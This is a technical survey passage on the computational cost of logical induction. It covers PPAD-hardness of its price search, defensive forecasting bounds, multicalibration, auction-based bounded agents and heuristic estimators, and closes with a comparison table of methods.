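Most complexity results on finding approximate fixed points concern PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In the standard example, a huge network consists of separate one-way paths and loops, and a fast program gives the neighbours of any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint. Following the path always works, but it can take exponentially many steps. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers consider it unlikely that such an algorithm exists.

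Finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-hard in several settings. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states that the problem is already hard in three dimensions if the permitted error is exponentially small. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that with many dimensions, even a constant error is hard to achieve for functions made of simple arithmetic operations. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that a discrete version remains hard on a grid with eight points along each side. Coarser prices therefore don't make the problem easy when there are many sentences.

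These results also apply to MarketMaker's task. Let $f$ be a continuous function that turns a list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list. Give each position $i$ a sentence with price $p_i$, and let a trader order $f_i(p) - p_i$ shares of it. If the trader buys, it gains $(f_i(p) - p_i)(1 - p_i)$ dollars when the sentence is true. This is at least $(f_i(p) - p_i)^2$, because $f_i(p)$ is at most 1. The same bound holds for a sale when the sentence is false. In its best world, the trader therefore gains at least

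$$\sum_i \big(f_i(p) - p_i\big)^2.$$

If MarketMaker finds prices $p$ at which this trader can gain at most $\eta$ dollars, then $p$ is within $\sqrt\eta$ of $f(p)$. A fast method that works for every possible order would therefore find approximate fixed points quickly, so MarketMaker's general task is PPAD-hard.

A *generalized circuit* is a network of simple gates whose connections may form loops. The task is to give every gate a value between 0 and 1 that is within $\varepsilon$ of what its inputs require. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Melissourgos, 2026) proves that this task is PPAD-complete for every constant $\varepsilon$ below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for $\varepsilon$ of at least 1/6. Hardness was previously known only for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/10.

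We can treat each gate's value as a price, replacing any gate that compares two numbers with a gradual version. Limiting the trader's gain to an allowance of $\eta$ dollars then keeps every gate's error at or below $\sqrt\eta$. The search is therefore PPAD-hard for any constant allowance below 1/36 of a dollar, or about 2.8 cents. MarketMaker's allowance falls below this on day 6.

LIA's method only has to work for the orders its own traders place, not for every possible order. The PPAD results therefore don't prove that LIA's search must be slow, though the argument about $\chi_n$ still rules out polynomial time.

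Choosing the price lists more cleverly saves little if the search can only test the orders at one list after another. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) considers searches that submit their tests in $k$ batches and use the results of each batch to choose the next. For a fixed number of dimensions $d$, the number of tests needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

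$$\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{\frac{d^{k+1}-d^k}{d^k-1}}.$$

The exponent is $d$ with one batch and falls toward $d-1$ as batches are added. For 20 sentences and an error of 0.01, ignoring constant factors, one batch takes $10^{40}$ tests, two take about $10^{38.1}$, and more batches approach $10^{38}$. Adapting the search reduces the number of tests about as much as removing one sentence would. A program that reads the formulas for the orders might do better on particular cases.

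MarketMaker only has to find prices at which the trader gains very little, which is easier than finding prices close to an exact equilibrium. *On Communication Complexity of Fixed Point Computation* (2019) reports that finding a point near an exact fixed point is complete for FIXP, a class that researchers believe is harder than PPAD.

### Can another forecasting method avoid the search?

Fixed points may be hard to avoid for any forecaster that has to pass many smooth tests. *Weak calibration* is a smooth form of calibration. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012), Hazan and Kakade show that if an algorithm could reach a weak calibration error of $\varepsilon^c$, for some constant $c > 0$, in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of possible outcomes, then a randomised algorithm could solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

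If players respond as well as they can to smoothly calibrated forecasts of each other's moves, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A fast forecaster would therefore let us find approximate Nash equilibria quickly, and finding them is PPAD-hard.

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) contrasts such forecasts with those found by solving a minimax problem, which takes only polynomial time. Minimax methods are enough for ordinary calibration, but logical induction can't simply switch to them because its traders respond to the day's actual prices. The time is also polynomial in the size of the minimax problem, which has $10^{40}$ options if it lists every possible forecast for 20 sentences to the nearest cent.

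### Relabelling the days

Reaching the same day can take very different amounts of work. The table shows how long a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second takes to finish day 106. The first step count grows slightly faster than any polynomial. The last is one step for each price list in the 20-sentence grid, with MarketMaker's original allowances.

| Steps on day $n$ | Total steps through day 106 | Time |
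|---|---|---|
| $n^{\log_2 n}$ | about $3\cdot 10^{14}$ | less than a millisecond |
| $2^n$ | about $1.6\cdot 10^{32}$ | 5 million years |
| $20^{20}\cdot 2^{20n}$ | about $10^{664}$ | about $10^{639}$ years |

Renumbering the days can also change a date without changing the amount of work. Suppose LIA publishes only its prices for days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and calls these days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If proofs take twice as long as the question's date, then under the earlier bound LIA's first good price on a theorem comes by about day $2^{746}$, which is day 746 in the new numbering. The computer still has to calculate all the prices in between, since each day's prices depend on the previous ones.

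Garrabrant used such a relabelling to relate logical inductors with different classes of traders, in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*. If $\mathbb{P}_n$ is a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders and the deductive process $D_n$, then

$$\mathbb{P}_{2^{2^n}} \text{ is a logical inductor for exponential-time traders and the deductive process } D_{2^{2^n}}.$$

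On day $n$, the new market uses the original market's prices from day $2^{2^n}$, so its first four days use the prices from days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. To prove the theorem, suppose an exponential-time trader exploits the new market, taking at most $c\cdot 2^{n^c}$ steps on day $n$ for some constant $c$. A second trader can place the same orders in the original market on day $2^{2^n}$ and do nothing on other days. Since $2^n$ eventually exceeds $n^c$, the number of steps is at most polynomial in $2^{2^n}$. The second trader therefore runs in polynomial time and exploits the original market, which is impossible.

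This proof needs the double exponent. On day $2^n$, a polynomial-time trader has at most about $2^{kn}$ steps for some constant $k$, which is too few to simulate a trader that needs $2^{n^2}$ steps. With the double exponent, day 10 of the new market is day $2^{1,024}$ of the original, or about day $1.8\cdot 10^{308}$.

LIA's profit cap carries over to the new market. The second trader's program needs only a short addition to recognise the right days, so if traders are weighted by program length, its cap rises by a constant factor. The market is protected against much stronger traders and its bounds have much earlier dates, but the computer does the same work as before.

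The converse of the theorem is false. Even if the prices on days $2^{2^n}$ form an exponential-time logical inductor, the prices on other days can be arbitrary, so the full sequence may not converge.

Other changes to LIA do save work, such as setting each program's starting day by its length. LIA's own list reaches a typical 100-bit program around day $2^{100}$, by which time LIA has made about $8\cdot 10^{59}$ program runs. With starting days set by length, the total through day 100 is at most $2.5\cdot 10^{30}$. Both schemes run up to about $10^{30}$ programs on the final day, but LIA's own list requires runs on far more days. A fair comparison between two logical inductors must therefore count total computation.

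### Weaker traders

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method works equally well with linear-time traders, whose running time on day $n$ is at most proportional to $n$. These traders take less work to run, and each can mention fewer sentences. The argument about $\chi_n$ then shows only that computing the market's prices must take more than linear time, so it no longer rules out a polynomial-time market. But searching for the prices is still a serious obstacle, because even a linear-time trader can write down a large network of gates.

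Some of the current proofs of the market's guarantees fail for the weaker market because they use traders that are too slow. The traders that enforce the laws of probability in the limit are fast enough, since they need only about $\log n$ steps to write their orders. But the trader in the convergence proof writes out $3n+2$ equations, and the day numbers in them make the total length slightly more than linear in $n$. The trader in the proof of non-dogmatism needs about $n^3\log n$ steps. Faster traders might be able to do the same jobs, in which case the guarantees would still hold.

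Limiting traders to linear time also removes the guarantee for patterns that take longer to write down. Suppose writing the $m$th sentence of a list takes $m$ steps. Betting on sentence number $n^2$ on day $n$ then takes at least $n^2$ steps, which is feasible for a polynomial-time trader but not for a linear-time one. Polynomial-time logical inductors eventually learn such a list at any polynomial pace, while the guarantee for linear-time traders covers only a fixed number of sentences a day.

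Relabelling the days can recover the stronger guarantees. The proof of Garrabrant's theorem also works for other classes of traders, and $2^n$ eventually exceeds every polynomial in $n$. So if a market is a logical inductor for linear-time traders, its prices on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on form a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders. Using the weaker class reduces the computation needed each day, but the stronger guarantees apply only to these increasingly rare days.

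Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest restricting how orders depend on prices, for example to piecewise linear functions. If the combined order had this form, the equilibrium prices on each piece would solve linear equations, so an exact equilibrium with rational prices would exist and MarketMaker would not need an allowance. Budgeter's orders do not keep this form, because it divides orders by an amount that depends on the prices. The design would also have to replace that step, and finding the right piece could still be hard.

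### Implementations

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements the 2016 algorithm but puts simplicity before efficiency. The user supplies a trading algorithm with each update, so the program doesn't have to run through a list of all traders. The package's description includes a short example but no running times.

After the first update in the example, the program prices "the sky is blue" at one dollar and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" at zero, although the first sentence implies the second. After the second update, the two prices swap. The program only has to choose prices that stop the supplied traders from gaining much, so early prices can be inconsistent if no trader bets against the inconsistency.

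No one appears to have published measurements of how a logical inductor's running time grows with the number of days, traders or sentences, and no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a better bound on LIA's running time. The practical test that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed would provide such measurements, but it would also need to record how much the prices improve per unit of computation.

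## Settings in which finite-time bounds are available

A forecaster can guarantee error bounds from the first round with little computation, but only by giving up much of logical induction's generality. It must assign a probability to one yes-or-no event at a time and learn each outcome before the next forecast, and it is guaranteed to pass only a limited class of tests. Defensive forecasting, a close relative of LIA, works under these conditions. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced it in *Defensive Forecasting* in 2005, eleven years before the logical induction paper.

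### Prices that a bettor cannot beat

In each round, a bettor first announces an order $S(p)$, the number of shares it will buy at each possible price $p$, with a negative number for a sale. The order must vary continuously with the price. The forecaster then sets a price, and the event either happens ($y = 1$) or doesn't ($y = 0$). The bettor gains

$$S(p)\,(y - p).$$

If the order is zero at some price, the forecaster chooses that price, and the bettor makes no bet. If the bettor would buy at every price, the forecaster charges a dollar, so the shares can't gain value. If the bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster sets the price at zero. A continuous order that is never zero must be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, so these cases cover every continuous order.

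For example, if a bettor's order is $0.6 - p$, the forecaster sets the price at 60 cents. A bettor with the order $1.5 - p$ would still buy half a share at one dollar, so the forecaster sets the price at one dollar. In both cases the bettor gains nothing, even if an opponent picks the outcome after seeing the price.

The rule fails if the tests are not continuous. In an example by the statistician Philip Dawid, the event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50 per cent, as with the self-referential sentences $\chi_n$. A test that separates forecasts below 50 per cent from all others detects an error of at least 50 cents in every round. Vovk and colleagues note that defensive forecasts approach 50 per cent on this sequence. Continuous tests don't detect the error because they can't sharply separate forecasts just below 50 per cent from those at or just above it.

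### A bound of half the square root of T

To get an error bound, the forecaster plays against a bettor that combines many tests. Let $f_1, \ldots, f_m$ be continuous functions of the price. One of them might be close to 1 for prices near 30 cents and zero elsewhere, to check whether events at that price happen about 30 per cent of the time. A test can also use public information about the event, such as the form of a sentence. Before round $t$, the forecaster's total bias on test $j$ is

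$$R_j = \sum_{i<t} f_j(p_i)(y_i - p_i).$$

The algorithm that Vovk gives in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, called K29\*, applies the price rule to the order

$$S_t(p) = \sum_j R_j f_j(p) + \left(\tfrac12 - p\right) K(p,p), \qquad K(p,q) = \sum_j f_j(p) f_j(q).$$

The function $K$ is a *kernel*, which measures how similar two prices are with respect to the tests. The first part of the order is to buy if earlier prices similar to $p$ were too low and to sell if they were too high. The second part pulls the price toward 50 cents.

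The proof follows the sum of squared biases, $Q = \sum_j R_j^2$. In round $t$ each $R_j$ changes by $f_j(p_t)(y_t - p_t)$, so $Q$ changes by

$$2(y_t - p_t)\sum_j R_j f_j(p_t) + (y_t - p_t)^2 K(p_t,p_t).$$

Since $y_t$ is 0 or 1, $(y_t-p_t)^2 = p_t(1-p_t) + (1-2p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. Substituting this turns the change in $Q$ into

$$2\,S_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t) + p_t(1-p_t)K(p_t,p_t).$$

The first term is twice the bettor's gain, which is never positive. If the kernel never exceeds 1, the second term is at most 1/4, so $Q$ is at most $T/4$ after $T$ rounds.

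Now take any test $f = \sum_j v_j f_j$ of norm 1, which means that $\sum_j v_j^2 = 1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\left|\sum_{t\le T} f(p_t)(y_t - p_t)\right| = \left|\sum_j v_j R_j\right| \le \sqrt{Q} \le \frac{\sqrt T}{2}.$$

After 10,000 rounds, the total bias is at most 50, or 0.005 per round. For a test of norm $c$, the bound is $c$ times as large. The proof also works for suitable infinite families of tests, which the algorithm handles using only the kernel.

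The inequality for $Q$ can't be improved in general. An opponent who sees the price can make the event happen when $S_t(p_t)$ is positive and prevent it otherwise. The bettor then never loses, so $Q$ grows by at least $p_t(1-p_t)K(p_t,p_t)$ each round.

A bias of 50 is also the standard deviation of the number of heads in 10,000 fair coin tosses. Someone who knew the coin was fair and always forecast 50 per cent would sometimes have a larger bias by chance, and over an infinite sequence the bias would exceed any fixed multiple of $\sqrt T$. K29\*, by contrast, never exceeds its bound. Vovk calls this a puzzle, because the true probabilities do worse on these tests but are surely more useful.

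### Sharp tests and weak tests

A test that picks out a narrow range of prices has a large norm. Vovk uses a family of tests, the Fermi–Sobolev space, in which the norm of $f$ is

$$\sqrt{\left(\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp\right)^2 + \int_0^1 f'(p)^2\,dp}.$$

Suppose a test is 1 for prices from 27 to 33 cents and falls steadily to zero at 23 and 37 cents. Its norm is about 7.1. The kernel for this family is at most 4/3, so the bias on the test is at most about $4.1\sqrt T$. After a million rounds, the bound is 4,083. If 100,000 of the prices fall where the test is 1, the average bias for that range is at most about 4 cents. After 10,000 rounds, with 1,000 prices in the range, the bound on the average bias is nearly useless, at 41 cents.

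K29\* has a better bound on gentle tests. Every test in the definition of smooth calibration error has a norm of at most $\sqrt2$ in this family, so K29\* keeps that error below $0.82\sqrt T$, or about 816 after a million rounds. Ji and Gu's lower bound shows that no forecaster can guarantee an error of smaller order than $\sqrt T$.

If the only test is the constant 1, K29\* starts at 50 per cent and afterward always predicts that the last outcome will repeat. Its total bias is always exactly +1/2 or −1/2, but if the outcomes alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

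Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe an even less meaningful success. A forecaster must name a limit that the outcome stays below in 90 per cent of rounds. It can do this without looking at any outcomes, by naming the highest possible value in nine rounds out of ten and the lowest in the tenth. The error in its success rate still shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so the value of a fast convergence rate is limited by the tests it covers.

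With better tests, the forecasts can be sensible. Vovk and colleagues ran a simpler version of the algorithm on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on the frequency of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose again but paused near 50 per cent, which would have been a reasonable forecast if the coin tosses had resumed.

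### The counterparts in logical induction

The parts of defensive forecasting correspond closely to those of LIA.

| Defensive forecasting | LIA |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no event per round | Every sentence in the day's orders |
| An outcome before the next forecast | A deductive process, which may settle a sentence much later or never |
| A bettor with continuous orders | The combined trader |
| A kernel that combines tests | TradingFirm, which combines traders |
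| A price at which the bettor can't gain | MarketMaker's prices |
| The intermediate value theorem | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem |
| No counterpart | Budgeter |

When there is only one price to set, the forecaster can use repeated halving to find a price at which the bettor's order is zero. If the bettor would buy at 0 cents and sell at one dollar, the forecaster tries 50 cents. If the bettor would still buy at 50 cents, such a price must lie between 50 cents and one dollar, so the forecaster tries 75 cents next. Twenty steps locate the price to within a millionth of a dollar. This method doesn't extend to MarketMaker, because an order for one sentence can depend on the prices of the others.

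Rounding barely changes the bound. If the forecaster stops halving in round $t$ once the order is below $1/(2t^2)$ shares, this adds less than 2 to $Q$ over all rounds, so the bound after 10,000 rounds rises from 50 to 50.02. If the kernel changes no faster than the price, about 40 halvings are enough in round 10,000. Each halving requires a sum over all past rounds, so the full run takes about two billion kernel evaluations, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. If the list of tests is short, the forecaster can store the totals $R_j$ instead of summing over past rounds each time.

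K29\* doesn't need Budgeter because $Q$ is a sum of squares. No square is negative, so results on other tests can't cancel a large bias on one. The bettor in K29\* can also go into debt, by up to $T/8$ dollars after $T$ rounds, whereas a trader that exploits a market must have bounded losses.

Timing is the largest difference. Garrabrant and colleagues' trader for provability induction has to wait for proofs, while K29\* updates every total before its next forecast. As with Hedge, running $d+1$ copies in rotation can handle a delay of $d$ rounds, but this raises the bound to $\sqrt{(d+1)T}/2$, and there is no bound if answers never arrive. With a delay of 100 rounds, the bound is about 502 after 10,000 rounds.

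### Experts who see the price

Hedge's experts commit to their forecasts before the learner does, while LIA's traders react to the day's prices. Defensive forecasting can compete with experts of this second kind, which Vovk calls "second-guessing" experts. Perdomo and Recht give a short algorithm for $N$ of them. For squared error, its regret against the best expert is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{2}$$

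after any number of rounds.

The algorithm keeps a sum of $N$ terms, one per expert, each equal to $e^{2r}$, where $r$ is the regret against that expert so far. The sum starts at $N$. Hoeffding's lemma shows that if the next outcome were a coin toss with probability $p$, the expected sum would not rise, for any $p$. The forecaster looks for a price at which the sum would be the same for either outcome. If no such price exists, it chooses zero or one dollar, whichever forecasts with certainty the outcome that would give the higher sum. The actual sum therefore never rises, so no term can exceed $N$.

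With 1,000 experts, the regret is at most 3.5. If experts start with unequal weights, the same argument gives a regret bound of $\frac12\ln(1/w)$ for an expert of weight $w$. For a weight of $2^{-100}$ this is 34.7, compared with LIA's bound of 284 under daily answers. The experts must respond continuously to the price, and there must be few enough of them to run them all every round.

### Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration

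An observer is a function $f(p,y)$ of the forecast price $p$ and the outcome $y$. Forecasts are *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of observers, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if each observer's average on the real outcomes is within $\varepsilon$ of its expected average when the outcomes are instead coin tosses with the forecast probabilities. Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021.

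Perdomo and Recht show that this is a condition on bias. For a yes-or-no outcome, an observer's real value minus its expected value on the coin toss is

$$\big(f(p,1) - f(p,0)\big)(y - p).$$

The forecasts therefore pass whenever their average bias on the test $f(p,1) - f(p,0)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For squared error, the test is $1 - 2p$. Suppose a forecaster's average bias on this test is at most 0.01, and it forecasts only 10 or 90 per cent. Its squared error would average 0.09 if the forecasts were true probabilities, so its actual average is between 0.08 and 0.10.

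*Multicalibration* requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. For example, a weather forecaster's 30 per cent forecasts might have to come true about 30 per cent of the time in summer, on weekends and near the coast, with each group checked separately. For mathematical sentences, the groups could be syntactic, such as equations or sentences that mention a certain program. Each test checks calibration on the sentences in one group whose prices are near one value.

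The method for experts also works for $N$ continuous tests with values between −1 and 1. Give each test two accounts, one that bets on positive bias and one on negative bias. If $B_j$ is the bias on test $j$ after $t$ rounds, the accounts hold

$$e^{\lambda B_j - \lambda^2 t/8} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-\lambda B_j - \lambda^2 t/8}.$$

All $2N$ accounts start with one dollar. Hoeffding's lemma again ensures that some price keeps their total from rising, so no account ever exceeds $2N$ dollars. Taking logarithms and choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{8\ln(2N)/T}$ gives

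$$|B_j| \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln(2N)} \quad\text{for every } j.$$

To bring the average bias on every test to $\varepsilon$ or below, it is enough to run for

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2N)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, with $\lambda$ set for that horizon. For 1,000 tests and an error of 0.01, this is about 38,000 rounds. A million tests need only about 73,000, but an error of 0.001 needs a hundred times as many rounds as an error of 0.01. K29\* with the same 1,000 tests has a bound of $\sqrt{NT}/2$, which requires 2.5 million rounds.

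Multicalibration with 100 groups and 21 price values requires 2,100 tests, and about 42,000 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01. This error is an average over all rounds, so the bound is a weak guarantee for rare cases. If a group and price occur together in only 1 per cent of rounds, a bias of 0.01 over all rounds could be a bias of one dollar within that group and price.

Adding tests increases the computation much more than it increases the number of rounds. A class with one test for each 100-bit program has $2^{100}$ members, and the formula gives about 350,000 rounds, but the forecaster must run $1.3 \cdot 10^{30}$ programs in every round. The class of all polynomial-time tests is infinite, so the formula gives no finite bound for it.

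If examples are independent random draws from one distribution, a forecaster can also stop learning. Perdomo and Recht run an online algorithm once through $n$ examples, which produces $n$ forecasting rules, and then pick one of those rules at random for each new case. Suppose the algorithm's total bias on the examples is at most $\mathcal R(n)$ for each of $N$ tests. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected bias on a new case is then at most

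$$\frac{\mathcal R(n)}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every test with values between −1 and 1. With a million examples, 1,000 tests and $\delta = 0.01$, the method above gives about 0.009. Questions such as "does this program halt within a million steps?" meet the condition if someone draws the programs at random. A list of ever harder theorems doesn't.

### Bounded rational agents

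Several other theories deal directly with uncertainty about logic and computation. In one of them, Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that choose among options and see only the chosen option's reward. In one example, an agent can take a known payment or an option that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. If efficient programs can't predict these digits, the agent should learn to choose the digit option whenever the known payment is below one half.

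The criterion compares an agent with *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward each round, and in the limit its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. If a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent estimates, the agent must have tested it and found that the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards grows without limit.

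Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, such an agent does at least as well on average as any option whose guaranteed payment an efficient program can identify. They give no bound on how long this takes, and they accept that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. For example, they do not require an agent to bet at even odds on digits of π "out-of-the-box".

The auction construction contains finite-time bounds, much as LIA contains a profit cap. Each round, the hypotheses bid for the right to choose. No hypothesis can bid more than its promised reward or its wealth. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, and the bid becomes the agent's estimate. In the paper's example, hypothesis $i$ also gets an allowance of $1/(t\,i^2)$ in round $t$.

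No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by no more than the total allowance. After $T$ rounds this is at most

$$\frac{\pi^2}{6}(1 + \ln T).$$

Over a million rounds, the exact allowance is about 24, or 0.000024 a round.

We can also calculate a round by which the agent trusts a good hypothesis. Suppose hypothesis 3 always promises a reward of one half and always delivers it. Its allowance reaches one half by round 51. From then on it can bid its full promise, so the agent's estimate is at least one half. Over a million rounds, the agent must therefore earn at least about 499,950. For hypothesis 10, the same argument gives about round $3\cdot 10^{21}$, because the allowance grows only logarithmically with time.

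A finite-time bound in this setting concerns rewards rather than regret, because an agent that doesn't randomise can't guarantee low regret when rewards may depend on its own choice. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 if the agent chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other would have given 1/2 more. Oesterheld and colleagues require only that the agent learn to choose the guaranteed reward.

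If the hypotheses run in time proportional to $g(t)$, the agent needs time $g(t)q(t)$, where $q$ can grow as slowly as one likes. Under mild conditions, the agent can't run within the hypotheses' time limit, much as no logical inductor can compute all its prices in polynomial time.

Oesterheld and colleagues were partly inspired by logical induction, but they object to it as a basis for decisions for a reason unrelated to speed. An agent that used a logical inductor's probabilities to maximise expected reward would need probabilities for the outcomes of options it doesn't take, and the inductor doesn't handle these well. They leave open whether their own criterion can be changed to give the consistency between beliefs that logical inductors have.

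Vanessa Kosoy has developed two further approaches. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, written with Alexander Appel, concerns hard problems with random inputs. An estimator is optimal if no other efficient estimator has a smaller average squared error, apart from a difference that vanishes as the problems grow. Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* concerns predicting a sequence when only some of its regularities may be known, for example that every second bit is zero. For a given list of regularities, its forecasts converge to agree with each one that the true source obeys.

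### Heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a method that needs no feedback. A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Its main principle is to treat two quantities as independent until an argument shows a connection.

Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If $x$ being prime and $x+2$ being prime are treated as independent events, the number of twin primes up to $N$ is about $N/(\ln N)^2$, which grows without limit. Known connections between the two events, such as the fact that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is, raise this estimate by about 30 per cent. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely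 many twin primes.

The same reasoning fails badly for pairs $x$ and $x+1$. It also predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many of these pairs consist of two primes, but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimator should correct itself once it receives this argument, but nothing bounds its error before then.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including respect for proofs and indifference to irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator that has all six. They don't require each new argument to improve the estimate, because even a valid argument can make it worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2.

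A suggested simpler test case is to estimate how often a logical circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Treating all gates as independent takes one pass through the circuit. In a small example, this method gives 30/64, or about 0.47, instead of the correct 0.25 because two gates share an input.

Random sampling has a finite-time bound for this task. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random inputs give an estimate within 0.01 of the correct answer with 99 per cent probability. But sampling can't distinguish a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ without about $2^{256}$ samples. Christiano and colleagues hope that arguments about a circuit's structure could distinguish them much faster. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, which again constrains its estimates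 without giving a rate.

Christiano and colleagues criticise logical induction for learning from results instead of judging arguments. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when it was first given the argument above, because it would learn to trust arguments of that kind only after they had made good predictions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

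### The methods compared

In the table, $T$ is the number of rounds and $N$ is the number of tests or experts. The compute estimates for defensive forecasting assume about 40 halvings per price.

| Method | Feedback required | Class of tests | Type of guarantee | Rate | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K29\* | Each outcome before the next forecast | Continuous tests of norm 1, kernel at most 1 | Total bias on any outcomes | $\sqrt T/2$ | 40 sums over past rounds |
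| Defensive forecasting with $2N$ accounts | Each outcome before the next forecast | $N$ continuous tests between −1 and 1 | Total bias on any outcomes | $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(2N)}$ | 40 passes through the tests |
| Defensive forecasting with experts | Each outcome before the next forecast | $N$ experts who may see the price | Regret in squared error | $(\ln N)/2$ | 40 passes through the experts |
| A rule learned from random examples | $n$ outcomes, then none | $N$ tests between −1 and 1 | Expected bias on new cases, with probability $1-\delta$ | $\mathcal R(n)/n + 2\sqrt{\ln(2N/\delta)/n}$ | One forecast |
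| Oesterheld and colleagues' auction | Reward of the chosen option | All hypotheses within a time limit | Average reward in the limit | None stated; total overestimation is at most $1.65(1+\ln T)$ | Slightly more than the time limit |
| Heuristic estimators | None | Arguments that the user supplies | Consistency between estimates | None | Unknown, since no estimator has all six properties |
| LIA | Proofs, which may come late or never | All polynomial-time traders | Cap on a trader's profit, for weight $w$ and budget $b$ | $3\cdot 2^b/w$ on every day | More than any polynomial |
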